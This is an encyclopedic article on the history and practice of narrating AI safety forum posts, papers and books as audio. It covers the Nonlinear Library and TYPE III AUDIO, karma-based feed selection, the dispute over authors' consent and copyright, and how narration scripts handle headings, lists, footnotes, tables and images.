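# Audio narration of AI safety forum posts, papers and books

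## What narration is and how it came to AI safety writing

Audio narration of AI safety writing is the reading aloud of texts about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and how to prevent them. The texts include forum posts, newsletters, course readings, academic papers and books. Publishers release the readings as podcasts or put them in a player on the web page beside the text. The narrator may be a volunteer, a professional, the author or text-to-speech software, which turns written text into spoken audio. The first projects used human narrators. In October 2021 the organisation Nonlinear started converting popular forum posts to audio automatically, and by the summer of 2023 two of the main forums were offering a synthetic narration of every new post.

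A narrator reads aloud a text that somebody has already written and mostly sticks to it. In an interview podcast such as AXRP, where Daniel Filan questions AI safety researchers, the ideas take shape in the conversation. People often group the two together. The EA Forum's *Audio* page, for instance, lists both Filan's 2023 interview with Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, and a volunteer's reading of a report on a forecasting tournament. A narration adds no argument of its own, but it lets people follow an existing one when they are driving, washing up or too tired to look at a screen.

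### Forums, karma and feeds

Much of the discussion of AI safety takes place on three web forums that share software and many writers. LessWrong grew out of an interest in human rationality, and a large part of it is now about AI. The Alignment Forum is smaller and hosts technical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Its posts also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the ways to do the most good and often rank AI among the greatest dangers to humanity.

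Readers of all three forums vote on posts, and these votes, which carry different weights, determine a post's score, called karma. Moderators also select a few posts as especially worth reading, called curated posts. Audio producers rely on both karma and curation because few listeners want every post a forum publishes. A typical audio feed for a forum includes the curated posts and those above some karma threshold.

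A feed turns a folder of recordings into a podcast. It is a text file, in a format called RSS, at a fixed web address. The feed for Radio Bostrom, a series of readings from papers by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, opens with the show's title, its language and a one-line description. Entries for the episodes follow, each with the address of a sound file. A podcast app fetches the feed at intervals and displays any new entries, so the listener only has to subscribe. Because the publisher needs only somewhere to host the files, a show can be run by one volunteer with a microphone or by an unattended script.

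### Human readers, 2017 to 2022

Readings of this sort go back at least to December 2017, the date of some episodes in the archive of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2017). The podcast follows a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, which was then called Slate Star Codex. Alexander writes about medicine, politics and many other subjects, and often returns to AI. The listing for *Astral Codex Ten Podcast*, which still names its earlier narrator, Jeremiah, describes the format as "just me reading Scott Alexander's blog posts". In 2020 the show's editor, Perrin Walker, who went by the name Solenoid Entity, took over both the reading and the publishing. He was also involved in most of the later projects.

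The first regular narration devoted to AI safety research was probably the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* of Rohin Shah and Robert Miles. Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote a weekly digest of new papers and posts, usually adding a paragraph of his own opinion after the longer summaries. Miles, who makes YouTube videos on the subject, read it aloud. The material was dense. The 17-minute episode for issue 173 covers DeepMind's work on how to divide a fixed computing budget between the size of a language model and the amount of its training data, and what the result might imply for forecasts of AI progress. That episode came out on 21 July 2022 and was the last of 100. The podcast depended on Shah's writing, and two weeks earlier he had apologised to readers for a long gap, saying he had been busy and a bit tired of writing and could not promise a weekly issue.

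David Reinstein recorded the first readings of EA Forum posts in June 2021, wanting something for "long drives/walks/chores". The readings included some of the comments and Reinstein's own remarks. On 5 July, in *The EA Forum Podcast is up and running*, Garrett Baker (writing as D0TheMath, 2021) announced a second show with three readings already recorded, including Ben Garfinkel's *Is Democracy a Fad?*. Baker planned to work through the recent winners of the forum's writing prize and asked for volunteers. A musician with editing experience offered to help with the sound, and Reinstein, who soon teamed up with Baker, set up a sign-up form for readers, all without anyone mentioning money.

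The readings stopped in January 2022. Reinstein, a volunteer, wrote that he was no longer sure people preferred them to the synthetic voice that Nonlinear had introduced three months before, though he preferred human narrators himself and the one listener who replied agreed with him. The Effective Altruism Forum Podcast feed resumed in September 2022 with weekly summaries of forum posts. Zoe Williams wrote them with support from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and Coleman Snell narrated them. The entry *Yearly salary for weekly written summaries* in Longterm Wiki's grants database records $57,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund for work that fits this description.

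Some authors also read their own texts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, recorded his blog posts on why this may be the most important century, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recorded some of his.

### The Nonlinear Library

Kat Woods of Nonlinear announced the Nonlinear Library on 19 October 2021. The library used text-to-speech software to turn each day's most upvoted posts from the three forums into a podcast. Nonlinear described itself as a "meta longtermist organization". Longtermism is the view that the distant future matters greatly to what people should do now, and "meta" means that the group tried to make other people's work more effective.

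The case for narration began with Nonlinear's argument that research changes nothing if hardly anyone reads it, and that researchers tend to write the next report when they could be promoting the last one. Woods illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose a report took 100 hours to write, and each relevant reader who finishes it does $1,000 worth of good. If 100 people finish it on the forum, the report is worth $100,000. If another 100 hear it on their way to work, its value doubles at almost no extra cost. This holds only if the commuters would not have read the report anyway and take in as much as readers do, and the post contains no data on either assumption.

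Nonlinear had considered hiring human readers remotely, but they would have cost at least $30 an episode, compared with about $1 for software, and might have managed seven articles a week. The team was also dissatisfied with existing text-to-speech apps, which crashed, lost the listener's place and made users add every article by hand. A podcast feed avoided most of these problems because the listener's usual app already handled playlists and playback speed. Nonlinear paid for the text-to-speech voices itself.

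Commenters argued mainly about consent. The software converted posts without their authors' permission, though authors could fill in a form if they objected. Woods thought asking each author was unworkable and estimated that fewer than 0.01% would mind. One commenter who did mind replied that the forum had fewer than 10,000 authors, so a single objection disproved the estimate. Others warned that one copyright lawsuit could do serious damage, and that nobody can fully withdraw a recording once it is online.

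Another reply argued that if every browser could read pages aloud as well as the library's synthetic voice, few people would think users needed an author's permission, and that the library could be seen as early access to such a tool. On this view, a human reading needs more permission than a synthetic one because it is closer to a new work based on the original. The comparison is weaker than it seems because a browser reads only to the person who has opened the page, while Nonlinear was publishing copies under its own name.

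Nonlinear still expanded the library. In April 2022 it added playlists of the most upvoted posts of all time, about 400 for each forum, and then a separate feed for each forum. The Alignment Forum feed reached 384 episodes and was still running in August 2024, Nonlinear's last full month of publishing. On 26 September 2024 Nonlinear closed the library and sent its listeners to the official channels that the forums had since set up.

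### LessWrong, Radio Bostrom and TYPE III AUDIO

LessWrong's podcast started in June 2022 with a human narrator. Two people had suggested the idea to a member of the site's team over dinner, and the team approached Walker, who was already reading Alexander's blog. When the podcast was announced about a week later, he had recorded five curated posts. In *Things Solenoid Narrates*, a 2024 list of his work, he expected to continue this podcast and Alexander's for as long as the income from Patreon, where listeners pay creators directly, justified the time.

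That same summer Peter Hartree was creating Radio Bostrom. He planned to have people record about 20 of Bostrom's most important papers, with a shorter introductory series for newcomers. Hartree had worked for several years for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund, part of the effective altruism movement, had given him $60,000 for independent study and a few "special projects", without mentioning audio. Shaun Acker was the narrator at the launch, and Walker eventually read about half of the papers.

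In October 2022 Hartree turned the effort into a company, TYPE III AUDIO. Its *Review of Q4* calls Radio Bostrom a pilot "in retrospect" and names the four people who started the company: Hartree as chief executive, Walker as narrator, Katy Moore in charge of quality and Jason Cotrebil as audio engineer. The company had five clients in its first three months: 80,000 Hours, the EA Forum, LessWrong, Carlsmith and the podcaster Joseph Walker. It also took over Radio Bostrom and raised $25,000 to market it.

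Hartree had grant money as well as clients' fees. Longterm Wiki's grant record *Human audio narration service for organisations and individuals in the EA community* shows that he received $300,000 in the month the company started, again from the EA Infrastructure Fund. This was a large grant for the fund, whose *June 2023* (2023) report gives a total of $11.27 million for the 264 applications it recommended in 2022, or about $43,000 each. Hartree's published reviews discuss clients, profits and investors but don't mention the grant. In TYPE III AUDIO's *Review of 2023 Q2* (2023), he wrote "for now, we bootstrap", meaning that he had put off looking for outside investors while he decided what to work on in 2024.

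The team originally planned to produce 500 hours of human narration within a year, or about 125 hours a quarter. Hartree then looked into synthetic voices, found them "quite good and improving rapidly", and added a target of at least 1,000 hours of synthetic narration. The team released 31.5 hours of human narration in the last quarter of 2022 and 46 in the second quarter of 2023, with Walker doing most of the reading. In June 2023 alone, the team's software narrated more than 200 posts.

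Those posts came from the EA Forum, which had opened an official podcast in December 2022 with human readings by TYPE III AUDIO. In its *Announcing* post, the EA Forum Team already mentioned working with Nonlinear on better synthetic readings. In *Announcement*, published on 30 May 2023, Hartree, Walker and colleagues (2023) introduced AI narration for all new posts. They presented it as a trial of a few weeks and a kind of "Nonlinear Library 2.0", and thanked Woods and her team for their advice. According to TYPE III AUDIO, LessWrong took the same step on 20 July 2023.

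According to TYPE III AUDIO's *Announcement*, Walker would keep reading most curated posts on LessWrong "for now". But on the EA Forum, human readings of curated posts ended in August. In another *Announcement* that month, Hartree, Walker and colleagues (2023) extended synthetic narration to archive posts with more than 100 karma. Some listeners complained about the change of voice.

### The feeds in 2026

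By late August 2026, TYPE III AUDIO was listing twelve feeds on its front page as a sample of its work. Seven of them showed the dates of recent episodes.

| Feed | Whose writing | Latest episode shown |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | An AI safety research organisation | 27 August 2026 |
| LessWrong: Curated and Popular | Forum authors | 26 August 2026 |
| ChinAI Newsletter | Jeffrey Ding, on AI in China | 24 August 2026 |
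| Sentinel Minutes | Forecasters who review global risks each week | 24 August 2026 |
| 80,000 Hours Career Guide | 80,000 Hours | 22 May 2026 |
| An Introduction to Utilitarianism | An online textbook | 28 March 2026 |
| AI Safety Fundamentals | Authors of course readings | 16 January 2026 |
| EA Forum: Curated & Popular | Forum authors | No date |
| Epoch AI Narrations | A research institute that tracks trends in AI | No date |
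| AI Frontiers | Contributors to an online magazine about AI | No date |
| CAIS AI Safety Newsletter | The Center for AI Safety | No date |
| Radio Bostrom | Nick Bostrom | No date |

A text can be released in more than one of these ways. For example, an investigation by Ryan Greenblatt and others into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents appeared on the LessWrong feed on 26 August and on Redwood Research's feed a day later. The forums also have larger feeds that the front page does not include. The EA Forum's feed for posts with at least 30 karma held 1,236 episodes in July 2025, and LessWrong's equivalent feed was active that November.

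In 2022 TYPE III AUDIO offered its services "to the longtermism and effective altruism communities", and Hartree called it a Spotify for people who want to solve the world's most pressing problems. In 2026 the company invites visitors to its front page to listen to "the best writing on AI and the future", and it mentions neither movement in its description of itself. It gives no reason for the new wording. Its list of feeds has changed less. All three organisations among its first five clients are still on it, as is the utilitarianism textbook, and most of the additions since 2022 are publications about AI.

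## How posts are chosen and sorted into feeds

Nonlinear used karma to choose which posts to narrate. A post from the EA Forum entered the Nonlinear Library once it had 25 karma, and one from LessWrong needed 30. The Alignment Forum had no minimum because so few people posted there. Nonlinear based these minimums on how often new posts appeared, how relevant they were to effective altruism and how good posts with a given score tended to be.

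The launch post called these figures "upvote thresholds", which left it unclear whether the software counted votes or karma. One listener noticed an episode made from a post with fewer than 25 votes but more than 25 karma. According to LessWrong's FAQ, votes from established users can be worth several points, so a post's karma is usually higher than its number of votes. A fairly small group of established users could therefore get a post into the library.

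AI safety research had a slight advantage. Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, so a technical post that reached only 12 karma there could still enter the library, while a productivity essay with the same score could not.

Kat Woods of Nonlinear did not plan to moderate the library, except perhaps to remove information that was clearly dangerous to spread. Even if the library grew to include almost everything, she expected to require at least five upvotes per post so that forum voters would do the moderating.

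When the forums introduced synthetic narration in 2023, they replaced the single threshold with two. Listeners could choose a small feed or a large one.

| Feed or playlist | What enters |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear Library | EA Forum posts with 25 karma, LessWrong posts with 30, all Alignment Forum posts |
| Nonlinear's "top of all time" playlists | About 400 of the most upvoted posts from each forum |
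| EA Forum and LessWrong, "Curated & Popular" | Curated posts and posts with 125 karma |
| EA Forum and LessWrong, "All audio" (LessWrong's is now called "30+ Karma") | Posts with 30 karma |

### What the thresholds meant in December 2025

GreaterWrong (2025), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, ranks each month's posts by karma. Its December list has 28 posts with at least 125 karma, from an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on staying sane (491) to an article on how middle powers might prevent superintelligence (127). The list ends on the 30th, but the site's listing for 31 December includes an updated forecast of AI timelines with 147 karma. At least 29 posts therefore reached 125 karma that month, or about one a day.

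The number of posts published that month has to be estimated. According to *Metric haven quick stats on how Inkhaven impacted LessWrong* (2025), the number of posts on the site rose from 477 to 749 during Inkhaven, a residency whose participants wrote something every day. If December's total was between those figures, the 29 posts were 4 to 6 per cent of it.

The share of posts with more than 30 karma is harder to estimate. Of the 22 posts in parts of GreaterWrong's listings for 19, 23 and 31 December, 11 had more than 30 karma and one had more than 125, but this is a small sample from around Christmas. *Metric haven* gives a median score of 16 before Inkhaven and 13 during it for authors who weren't taking part, so fewer than half of their posts can have reached 30. A reasonable guess is that a quarter to a half of posts qualify, which at 477 posts a month would mean four to eight episodes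 a day.

The 29 posts above 125 take about six and a half hours to read in total, and longer to listen to. Two posts account for a third of that reading time: an 83-minute review of technical AI safety research and a 52-minute fundraising appeal by the team that runs LessWrong.

### What karma lets in and keeps out

Readers vote for a post because they want to see more like it, so a popular post may not make good listening. The long review is a reference work that most people would search or skim. At the other extreme, a one-minute notice that OpenAI had started a blog about alignment research reached 120 karma, enough for the larger feed. Some Nonlinear Library listeners complained about episodes of less than a minute that consisted of a few links or a quick question to other users.

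Question posts are awkward to narrate because the answers are in the comments. In December 2025 a user asked why Yudkowsky makes abrasive public comments. The post takes a minute to read and received 96 karma and 65 comments. Its karma alone would put it in the larger feed, but someone who heard only the post would miss nearly everything of interest. A listener to the Nonlinear Library suggested that the narrator announce such posts as questions and read the top answer or two.

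David Reinstein, who had recorded some of the first EA Forum readings, wanted the discussions under posts narrated too. He argued in a reply to *Announcing audio narrations of EA Forum posts* that the discussion is often more valuable than the post. The project's representative wanted to start experimenting immediately, but admitted that the project had not followed through on a plan to include replies to one post by Michael Nielsen. The feeds' published rules still cover only posts.

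Link posts direct readers to a document on another site, often with only a summary on the forum. Voters may be upvoting the document, but the software narrates the summary. For example, it narrated only the summary of *AGI and lock-in*, a report about whether advanced AI could make a society's institutions or values permanent, and a listener asked for the full document instead. The project's representative agreed that narrating the full document would often be valuable.

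A commenter on TYPE III AUDIO's 2023 trial estimated that a post's karma settles after three to seven days, so a program that checks scores only on the first day will miss posts that rise slowly. Checking for longer catches these posts, but their episodes come out after much of the discussion has ended. Nonlinear described its selection as "each day's top upvoted articles". Soon after the launch, a regular listener reported that the feed was missing most of the EA Forum posts that met the threshold and some of a series of conversations published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The listener didn't know why, and late votes are one possible explanation.

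Older posts need a separate rule because a feed limited to new posts leaves out everything published before it started, and many old posts have modest scores. When TYPE III AUDIO suggested narrating posts from LessWrong's archive with more than 100 karma, a user pointed out that this would exclude many good posts, including parts of the Sequences, the essays by Yudkowsky on which the site was founded. The company didn't expect to narrate the whole archive, because most old posts would attract very few listeners, but it offered to add important sequences regardless of their scores.

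Curation corrects some of these faults. LessWrong's moderators choose about three posts a week, and according to the FAQ they almost never pick organisational announcements or news that won't matter in a few years. Posts selected by karma aren't filtered this way. At least two of the December posts above 125 were fundraising appeals, and another was an essay about greeting 1,000 people at five in the morning. Curation can also add a post that just misses the threshold. *You Can Just Buy Far-UVC*, about lamps that kill germs in the air, finished on 123 karma, so it would have entered the smaller feed only if a moderator had curated it.

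### Sorting posts into feeds

The original Nonlinear Library put posts from all three forums in one feed. A listener who wanted only the EA Forum said that the more episodes piled up in the app, the less likely they were to play any. Another user offered to build a filtered version if five people asked for it. Nonlinear introduced separate feeds in 2022 and planned to add others by subject, such as animal welfare and global health.

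It also used post scores to make "top of all time" playlists for people who wanted to catch up. A LessWrong user found that the first four entries in one playlist included a list of recommended textbooks and the preface to Yudkowsky's collected essays, neither of which makes much sense as a separate episode. The user suggested narrating whole sequences, since their authors had already put the posts in order. On the EA Forum, TYPE III AUDIO later released its archive narrations more slowly, adding only two "classic posts" a week to the podcast feeds, on Mondays and Thursdays.

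Listeners can follow a single author's feed in a podcast app, much as they would subscribe to a column. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long commentaries on AI news, has one called *LessWrong posts by zvi*. It held 442 episodes by November 2025 and was still adding them in October 2026, and the podcast database Rephonic lists it as a daily show. Only one of his December 2025 posts, *Little Echo*, was among GreaterWrong's top 50 for the month. Others scored 49, 57 and 62. Listeners who follow Mowshowitz through the smaller LessWrong feed will therefore miss most of what he writes, but if they switch to the larger one they will also get several other people's posts every day.

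TYPE III AUDIO once hoped to let listeners build their own feeds. An early version of its website had an "Add to feed" button for episodes, playlists and people. Its page for the AI researcher Richard Ngo compared the idea to following someone on Twitter, "but for audio".

The two-threshold system caused some confusion when the EA Forum adopted it in June 2023. The forum already had a podcast called "EA Forum (All audio)", which had started when human narrators were reading only a few posts. Synthetic narration of every post with 30 karma would have raised the output to about four episodes a day, and the TYPE III AUDIO and EA Forum teams believed that most subscribers didn't want this. They renamed the existing feed "Curated & Popular" and gave the name "All audio" to a new one. Subscriptions follow a feed's address, so existing subscribers kept getting the smaller selection, and anyone who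 wanted everything had to subscribe to the new feed. The teams offered no survey or listening figures for their judgement, but sending too few episodes was the safer mistake, because subscribers can look for more but may unsubscribe if their app fills up.

### The missing link to the original post

A listener who wants to see a graph, read the comments or check a source has to find the written post. The Nonlinear Library's episodes opened with the title, the author and the name of the forum, but the main feed's episode descriptions contained no link. Listeners requested links more often than any other feature. One listener saved posts to reread later and, after hearing several short episodes on a commute, wanted to look up authors' other work.

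Nonlinear managed to add links on Spotify and in some of the smaller feeds, but not in the main one. Woods blamed "obscure technical reasons" and the shortcomings of podcast players. When a listener said they remembered Nonlinear leaving the links out on purpose, Woods denied this and said that concern about keeping an audience had played no part.

TYPE III AUDIO put a link in every description from the start of its 2023 trial. It initially left out authors' names but added them after a listener complained, and it agreed to consider showing karma. The notes for a January 2026 LessWrong episode include chapter times, the date of first publication, the post's address and a statement that the narration omits 15 footnotes. By October 2026, the links in Mowshowitz's feed also had tags identifying clicks from episode descriptions, which lets the site count how many listeners visit the page.

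The players on the forums' own pages let readers go from a post to its narration. In 2022, a LessWrong user proposed a bot that would comment under each post once a narration existed, because authors and readers had no easy way of knowing. The speaker icon at the top of the page later made the bot unnecessary.

### The dispute over consent

Nonlinear's opt-out form let authors have one post removed or keep all their work out of the library permanently. One commenter doubted Woods's claim that asking everyone first wasn't feasible, arguing that a program that can collect posts, check their karma and turn them into speech can also message each author and wait for a yes. Another said they would accidentally ignore at least a fifth of such messages. Others suggested that the forums add a checkbox to the form for publishing a post.

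Even if every author had liked the idea of audio, deleted and edited posts would still have raised objections. A person who deletes a post usually wants it gone, but at launch the library had no process for removing the matching episode. Woods added one to a to-do list. Edits were a milder problem. A LessWrong user imagined an author adding a note that everything in an essay was wrong while the old narration continued to play. TYPE III AUDIO could replace a recording on request and planned to detect major changes automatically.

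Reputation was another concern. One author did not object in principle to having their posts turned into a podcast, but wanted to look at any service before deciding whether to be associated with it. Another commenter asked if authors could hear a narration before it was released, because a synthetic voice might garble a technical post badly enough to mislead people. Woods suggested that authors use the form in such cases, and was considering a rule to exclude posts with too many images or numbers.

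A defender of the project argued that breaking copyright law didn't matter much if the authors were happy, since only they could sue. The defender compared this to founders working for their own company for less than the minimum wage. Someone replied that they had disliked it when effective altruist organisations used this reasoning to misuse their data. The defender then agreed that nobody should use an author's work against the author's wishes. The two sides still disagreed mainly about whether Nonlinear should have to ask the author, or the author should have to notice the podcast and fill in a form.

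### How the arguments fare under copyright law

American law mostly supports the critics on permission. Authors have the exclusive right to reproduce their work, including in sound recordings, and to distribute the results. The statute also lists sound recordings as an example of derivative works. It makes no exception for recordings made by software, so the defenders' distinction between automatic and human reading makes little legal difference.

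Even tools that read only to their owners have drawn copyright objections. In 2009 Amazon released an e-reader that could read books aloud, and the Authors Guild objected that this infringed audio rights. Amazon did not agree, but it let rights holders turn the feature off for individual titles. This was also an opt-out, although it applied to books that Amazon was already licensed to sell.

Nonlinear's best legal defence would have been fair use, which permits some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the kind of work, how much of it was taken and the effect on its market. The library was free and educational, and the posts were already public and mostly factual, which would have helped Nonlinear. But the library used whole posts and added no commentary, which would have weakened the defence. One commenter thought the library also deprived authors of the chance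 to sell recordings, while another replied that hardly anyone makes money from forum posts. The second commenter was probably right, but a court could still have found that using the entire text for its original purpose was not fair use.

The precedents raised in the thread don't settle the matter. In *Righthaven v. Hoehn*, a man posted a complete newspaper article in an online discussion. A trial judge called this fair use, but the appeals court threw out that part of the ruling and dismissed the case only because Righthaven didn't own the necessary rights. A commenter also said that publishers had sued Audible over synthetic reading, but that lawsuit was about captions, which turned speech into text, and it ended in a settlement.

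The critics' warning of a ruinous lawsuit was less convincing. The owner of an American work normally has to register it before suing. Only owners who registered early enough can claim statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss. Few forum authors are likely to have registered their posts, and they would struggle to show that a free recording of a free text had cost them much money. A demand that the hosting company take the episode down was a more realistic threat.

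### The forums' licences

The EA Forum decided to get permission in advance. It first proposed a Creative Commons licence that would let anyone reuse posts noncommercially, citing podcasts as one reason. A user objected that authors owned their posts and that the forum couldn't impose a licence without their explicit consent. Several people also argued for allowing commercial use, and the forum agreed. This was convenient for narration because TYPE III AUDIO charges its clients.

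Ben West (2022) announced the final rule on behalf of the forum's team. From 1 December 2022, everything on the EA Forum, including comments and short posts, would come under the CC BY 4.0 licence. Anyone may copy and adapt such material, even for profit, if they credit the author, link to the licence and indicate any changes. For posts published since that date, the licence also requires the link to the original that the Nonlinear Library's listeners kept requesting, where reasonably practicable.

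Authors cannot withdraw the permission later, because the *Terms of Use* (2022) of Effective Ventures, the foundation that ran the forum, makes the licence irrevocable. Under Nonlinear's system, an unhappy author could fill in a form. The licence does not cover linked pages, so the sure way to keep control of a text is now to publish it on another site and post a link. A narrator who wants to read the full linked document still needs separate permission.

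On the new system's first day, one user had already written several comments without seeing any notice of the licence when the consent box appeared, then disappeared before they had agreed to anything. They no longer wanted to use the forum. The team fixed the fault and asked everyone who had used the box that morning to tick it again. It later moved the box to the sign-up process, so an author may see it only once. In the argument over the Nonlinear Library, a commenter had warned that a small, easily missed checkbox could make narration legal without making it right. The forum consulted users beforehand and announced its licence, which addresses much of that concern, but many authors may not remember what they agreed to.

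The licence didn't cover older posts. When TYPE III AUDIO extended synthetic narration to the EA Forum's archive in August 2023, a user named Kirsten asked whether it had copyright permission for them. Two years earlier, a user of the same name had told Woods that she misunderstood copyright. The team replied that it did not have permission and would email each author whose post it planned to narrate. Like Nonlinear, the official project had published before getting permission, although it acknowledged the problem when somebody raised it. Another author, who found a recording of an old post and couldn't remember being asked, was glad to have it and only wanted to know who owned the audio.

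LessWrong has no equivalent licence. Under MIRI's *Privacy Policy and Terms of Use*, authors keep the rights to their posts and let the site use them for its "normal and intended purposes", which include giving people access to the website. An audio player on the page fits that description fairly well, and a podcast run by the site arguably does too, though the terms predate both and don't mention narration. The terms also prohibit automated collection of the site's pages and give no general permission to outside publishers.

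A user asked LessWrong to adopt a Creative Commons licence. A member of the team replied that some people had hesitated to post because they might lose rights or a chance to publish elsewhere. The team had inherited the terms from an earlier version of the site, and kept them so that authors who joined at different times would have the same agreement.

Official feeds also removed much of the objection about association, because the publisher was now the forum where the author had chosen to post. Anyone, including an independent project, may narrate anything written on the EA Forum since December 2022 without asking, if they give proper credit, but a new version of the Nonlinear Library would still need authors' permission to narrate LessWrong posts.

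## Turning a written post into a script for listening

Plain text-to-speech software pronounces whatever text it finds, in order, but a forum post is a web page with headings, links, charts and sometimes mathematics. TYPE III AUDIO added a step in which software first writes a narration script. The script is a version of the post with some parts removed, some reworded and some replaced by brief spoken remarks, which the company calls audio notes.

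### From web address to episode

By the end of 2022, TYPE III AUDIO had built a system that extracted the text from any web address, applied automatic changes and put the script in a Google Doc for a person to review. A text-to-speech service would then read it aloud. The company kept the automatic changes in a database, which it planned to extend through heavy testing in January 2023. It wrote in *hello listeners* that it expected people to edit scripts where necessary, for example to describe graphs and images.

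This review seems to have stopped as output grew. According to TYPE III AUDIO's *Year 1 review*, the company's audio player automatically creates a narration when it loads on a web page, and releases the narration to the client's podcast feed if the post meets criteria such as a karma threshold. By then the software was narrating more than 500 posts a month for the EA Forum and LessWrong. Spending ten minutes checking each script would have taken 83 hours a month, or about half a full-time job, in a company with the equivalent of 2.4 full-time staff. Instead, listeners did much of the checking by reporting mistakes through a feedback button on the player, and TYPE III AUDIO updated the software daily in response.

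According to TYPE III AUDIO's *Audio embed player*, the player searches a database of narrations for the address of the current page. It loads the recording if there is one and makes a new one if not, so a site's owner can add narration to every page with a single piece of code. The first visit to a new post starts this process, often before the author has finished correcting the text.

### Symbols, headings and quotations

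TYPE III AUDIO's *AI narration* compares the company's scripts with episodes of the Nonlinear Library. One post on biosecurity mentioned "DURC/ePPP research", abbreviating two overlapping categories of risky work on germs. Nonlinear's voice skipped the slash and pronounced the second abbreviation "ep". TYPE III AUDIO's software replaces most slashes with "or" and spells out abbreviations letter by letter, unless its database has a different pronunciation. In a post on landmines, Nonlinear's voice read "IED", an improvised bomb, as "E D" and "2/3rds" as "two three R D S".

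The last example also shows why the rules need exceptions. A program that replaced every slash with "or" would read 2/3 as "two or three". When the company introduced the service on LessWrong, it promised to handle specialist terms gracefully, but the narration of that announcement mispronounced LaTeX, the system mathematicians use to write formulas. Such mistakes are easy to fix, because one new database entry corrects the word in every later narration.

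TYPE III AUDIO was picking out a rival's mistakes, and Nonlinear's listeners were often more generous. One said that Nonlinear's launch recording lacked some of the formatting errors common in other text-to-speech programs. Nonlinear had also corrected recurring mispronunciations before the launch and asked listeners to report any others. Both projects used rules, but TYPE III AUDIO had more of them and applied them to a post's structure as well as its words.

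One listener complained that the Nonlinear Library ran headings and quotations into the surrounding text, and suggested longer pauses for headings and a different voice for quotations. Another wanted Nonlinear to set its standard introduction and ending apart from the post. Someone replied that this would probably take two or three lines of code, since the speech service Nonlinear appeared to be using accepted tags for pauses, emphasis and pitch. The same tags could have set headings apart too. TYPE III AUDIO announced headings with spoken notes.

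It also lists headings, with their times, in the episode notes. The notes for *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, by Adele Lopez (2025), contain 27 of them, so a listener can jump to any section of an episode that lasts more than 40 minutes. But the list is flat, so "As Parasites", "Emergent Parasites" and "Agentic Parasites" appear one after another, with nothing to show that the last two are kinds of the first. Some lists are also incomplete. In November 2026 the notes for a 25-minute episode on LessWrong's feed gave one heading, followed only by a count of the 12 remaining sections.

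A listener who misses the start or end of a quotation may attribute it to the wrong person. Another November episode, by Fiora Starlight, opens with a first-person passage about the prospect of ceasing to exist. The speaker is the AI model Claude Opus 4, but its name comes only at the end of the passage. Readers can see straight away that this is a quotation, but listeners will assume at first that the author is talking about herself unless the narrator introduces the quotation or changes voice.

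### Lists, links and code

TYPE III AUDIO's scripts announce some lists, and this caused the best-documented failure. In the narration of the LessWrong announcement, the voice said "That's the end of that list" after a passage that contained no list. A few seconds later, it announced a list of bullet points before reading the subheading above it, instead of after. The listener who reported both errors guessed that the software had mistaken a colon for the start of a list.

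TYPE III AUDIO didn't confirm this guess. It said its rules for lists were fairly complex because it wanted to keep the useful notes without repeating them too often. A web page's code normally marks where each list begins and ends, so a program can use those marks to add both notes, or leave both out when a list is too short to need them. Lists are harder to handle when writers type their own dashes or numbers, because the code then marks the items as ordinary paragraphs.

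The software reads linked words as part of the sentence, so listeners can't tell where a link leads or that there is one. It also leaves out long web addresses and academic citations, which would be tedious to hear. But forum authors often use links as their references. If an author writes that a method works and links to an experiment, listeners hear the claim without learning that the author offered evidence for it. One listener noticed that the Nonlinear Library didn't indicate important links and suggested a warning at the start of posts with many of them.

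Code causes a similar problem. The software replaces each block of code with a short spoken placeholder, since few people want to hear brackets and semicolons. A post about how the language model GPT-2 represents the positions of words had several blocks in a row, and the software repeated the placeholder for each one. TYPE III AUDIO promised a fix within a week, presumably by merging neighbouring blocks. It also admitted that this was an unusual case where it would have been better to read the contents. The software goes by the formatting, so it replaces a block whether it contains a program or a few lines of text that the author wanted to set apart.

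### Footnotes, tables and appendices

The Nonlinear Library read footnotes straight after the article without announcing them, so the post seemed to continue with a string of unrelated remarks. TYPE III AUDIO instead separated footnotes by purpose in its early samples. It used a post in which some footnotes were important for understanding the argument and one only gave a reference, which it thought a narration should mention but not read out.

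LessWrong's episodes now follow a simpler rule, at least in many cases. The narration omits footnotes, and the episode notes give the number omitted, which was three for Lopez's post. Of 11 episodes that LessWrong released in mid-November 2026, three had similar notices, for one, three and six footnotes. Listeners can tell from these notices that something is missing, but not whether it matters. An omitted footnote may be a page reference or the condition under which the author's main claim is true.

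Google's automatic audiobook narration also leaves out footnotes, tables and the text of figures by default. But the publisher sees the omitted passages crossed out in an editable text and can restore a single passage or a whole category.

TYPE III AUDIO's *Narration markup* describes three tags that site owners can add to a page's code to change what the software reads aloud. One excludes a passage, such as an invitation to subscribe. Another adds an audio note that doesn't appear on the page, such as a remark that the chart above shows a quantity doubling about every seven months. The third includes something the software would normally leave out.

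It normally names appendices but doesn't read them, and it announces collapsed boxes and long examples without reading their contents. The third tag covers these and tables, so an owner who wanted a particular footnote read aloud would have to repeat it in an audio note. All of this requires access to the page's code, which someone writing in a forum's editor may not have.

When a post contained a table, early scripts only announced it and referred the listener to the original post. Current scripts also include the caption or the column headings. If the owner asks for the whole table, the software reads it row by row and repeats the column name before each value. In the company's example, a table of AI models and the length of the tasks they can complete, a row would become something like "Model: GPT-5. Time horizon: 138 minutes." The listener can tell what each number means but has to remember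 earlier rows to compare them. The software reads tables of up to about 3,000 words, or roughly 20 minutes of audio, and only announces longer ones.

### Images

A narration can replace an image with its caption or its alt text, a description in the page's code meant mainly for blind people, whose software reads it aloud. In the EA Forum's 2023 trial, the narrations included captions but skipped alt text. TYPE III AUDIO had written code to read alt text but thought it had forgotten to release that code. By the time the service reached LessWrong in July, the company listed alt text among the things it narrated.

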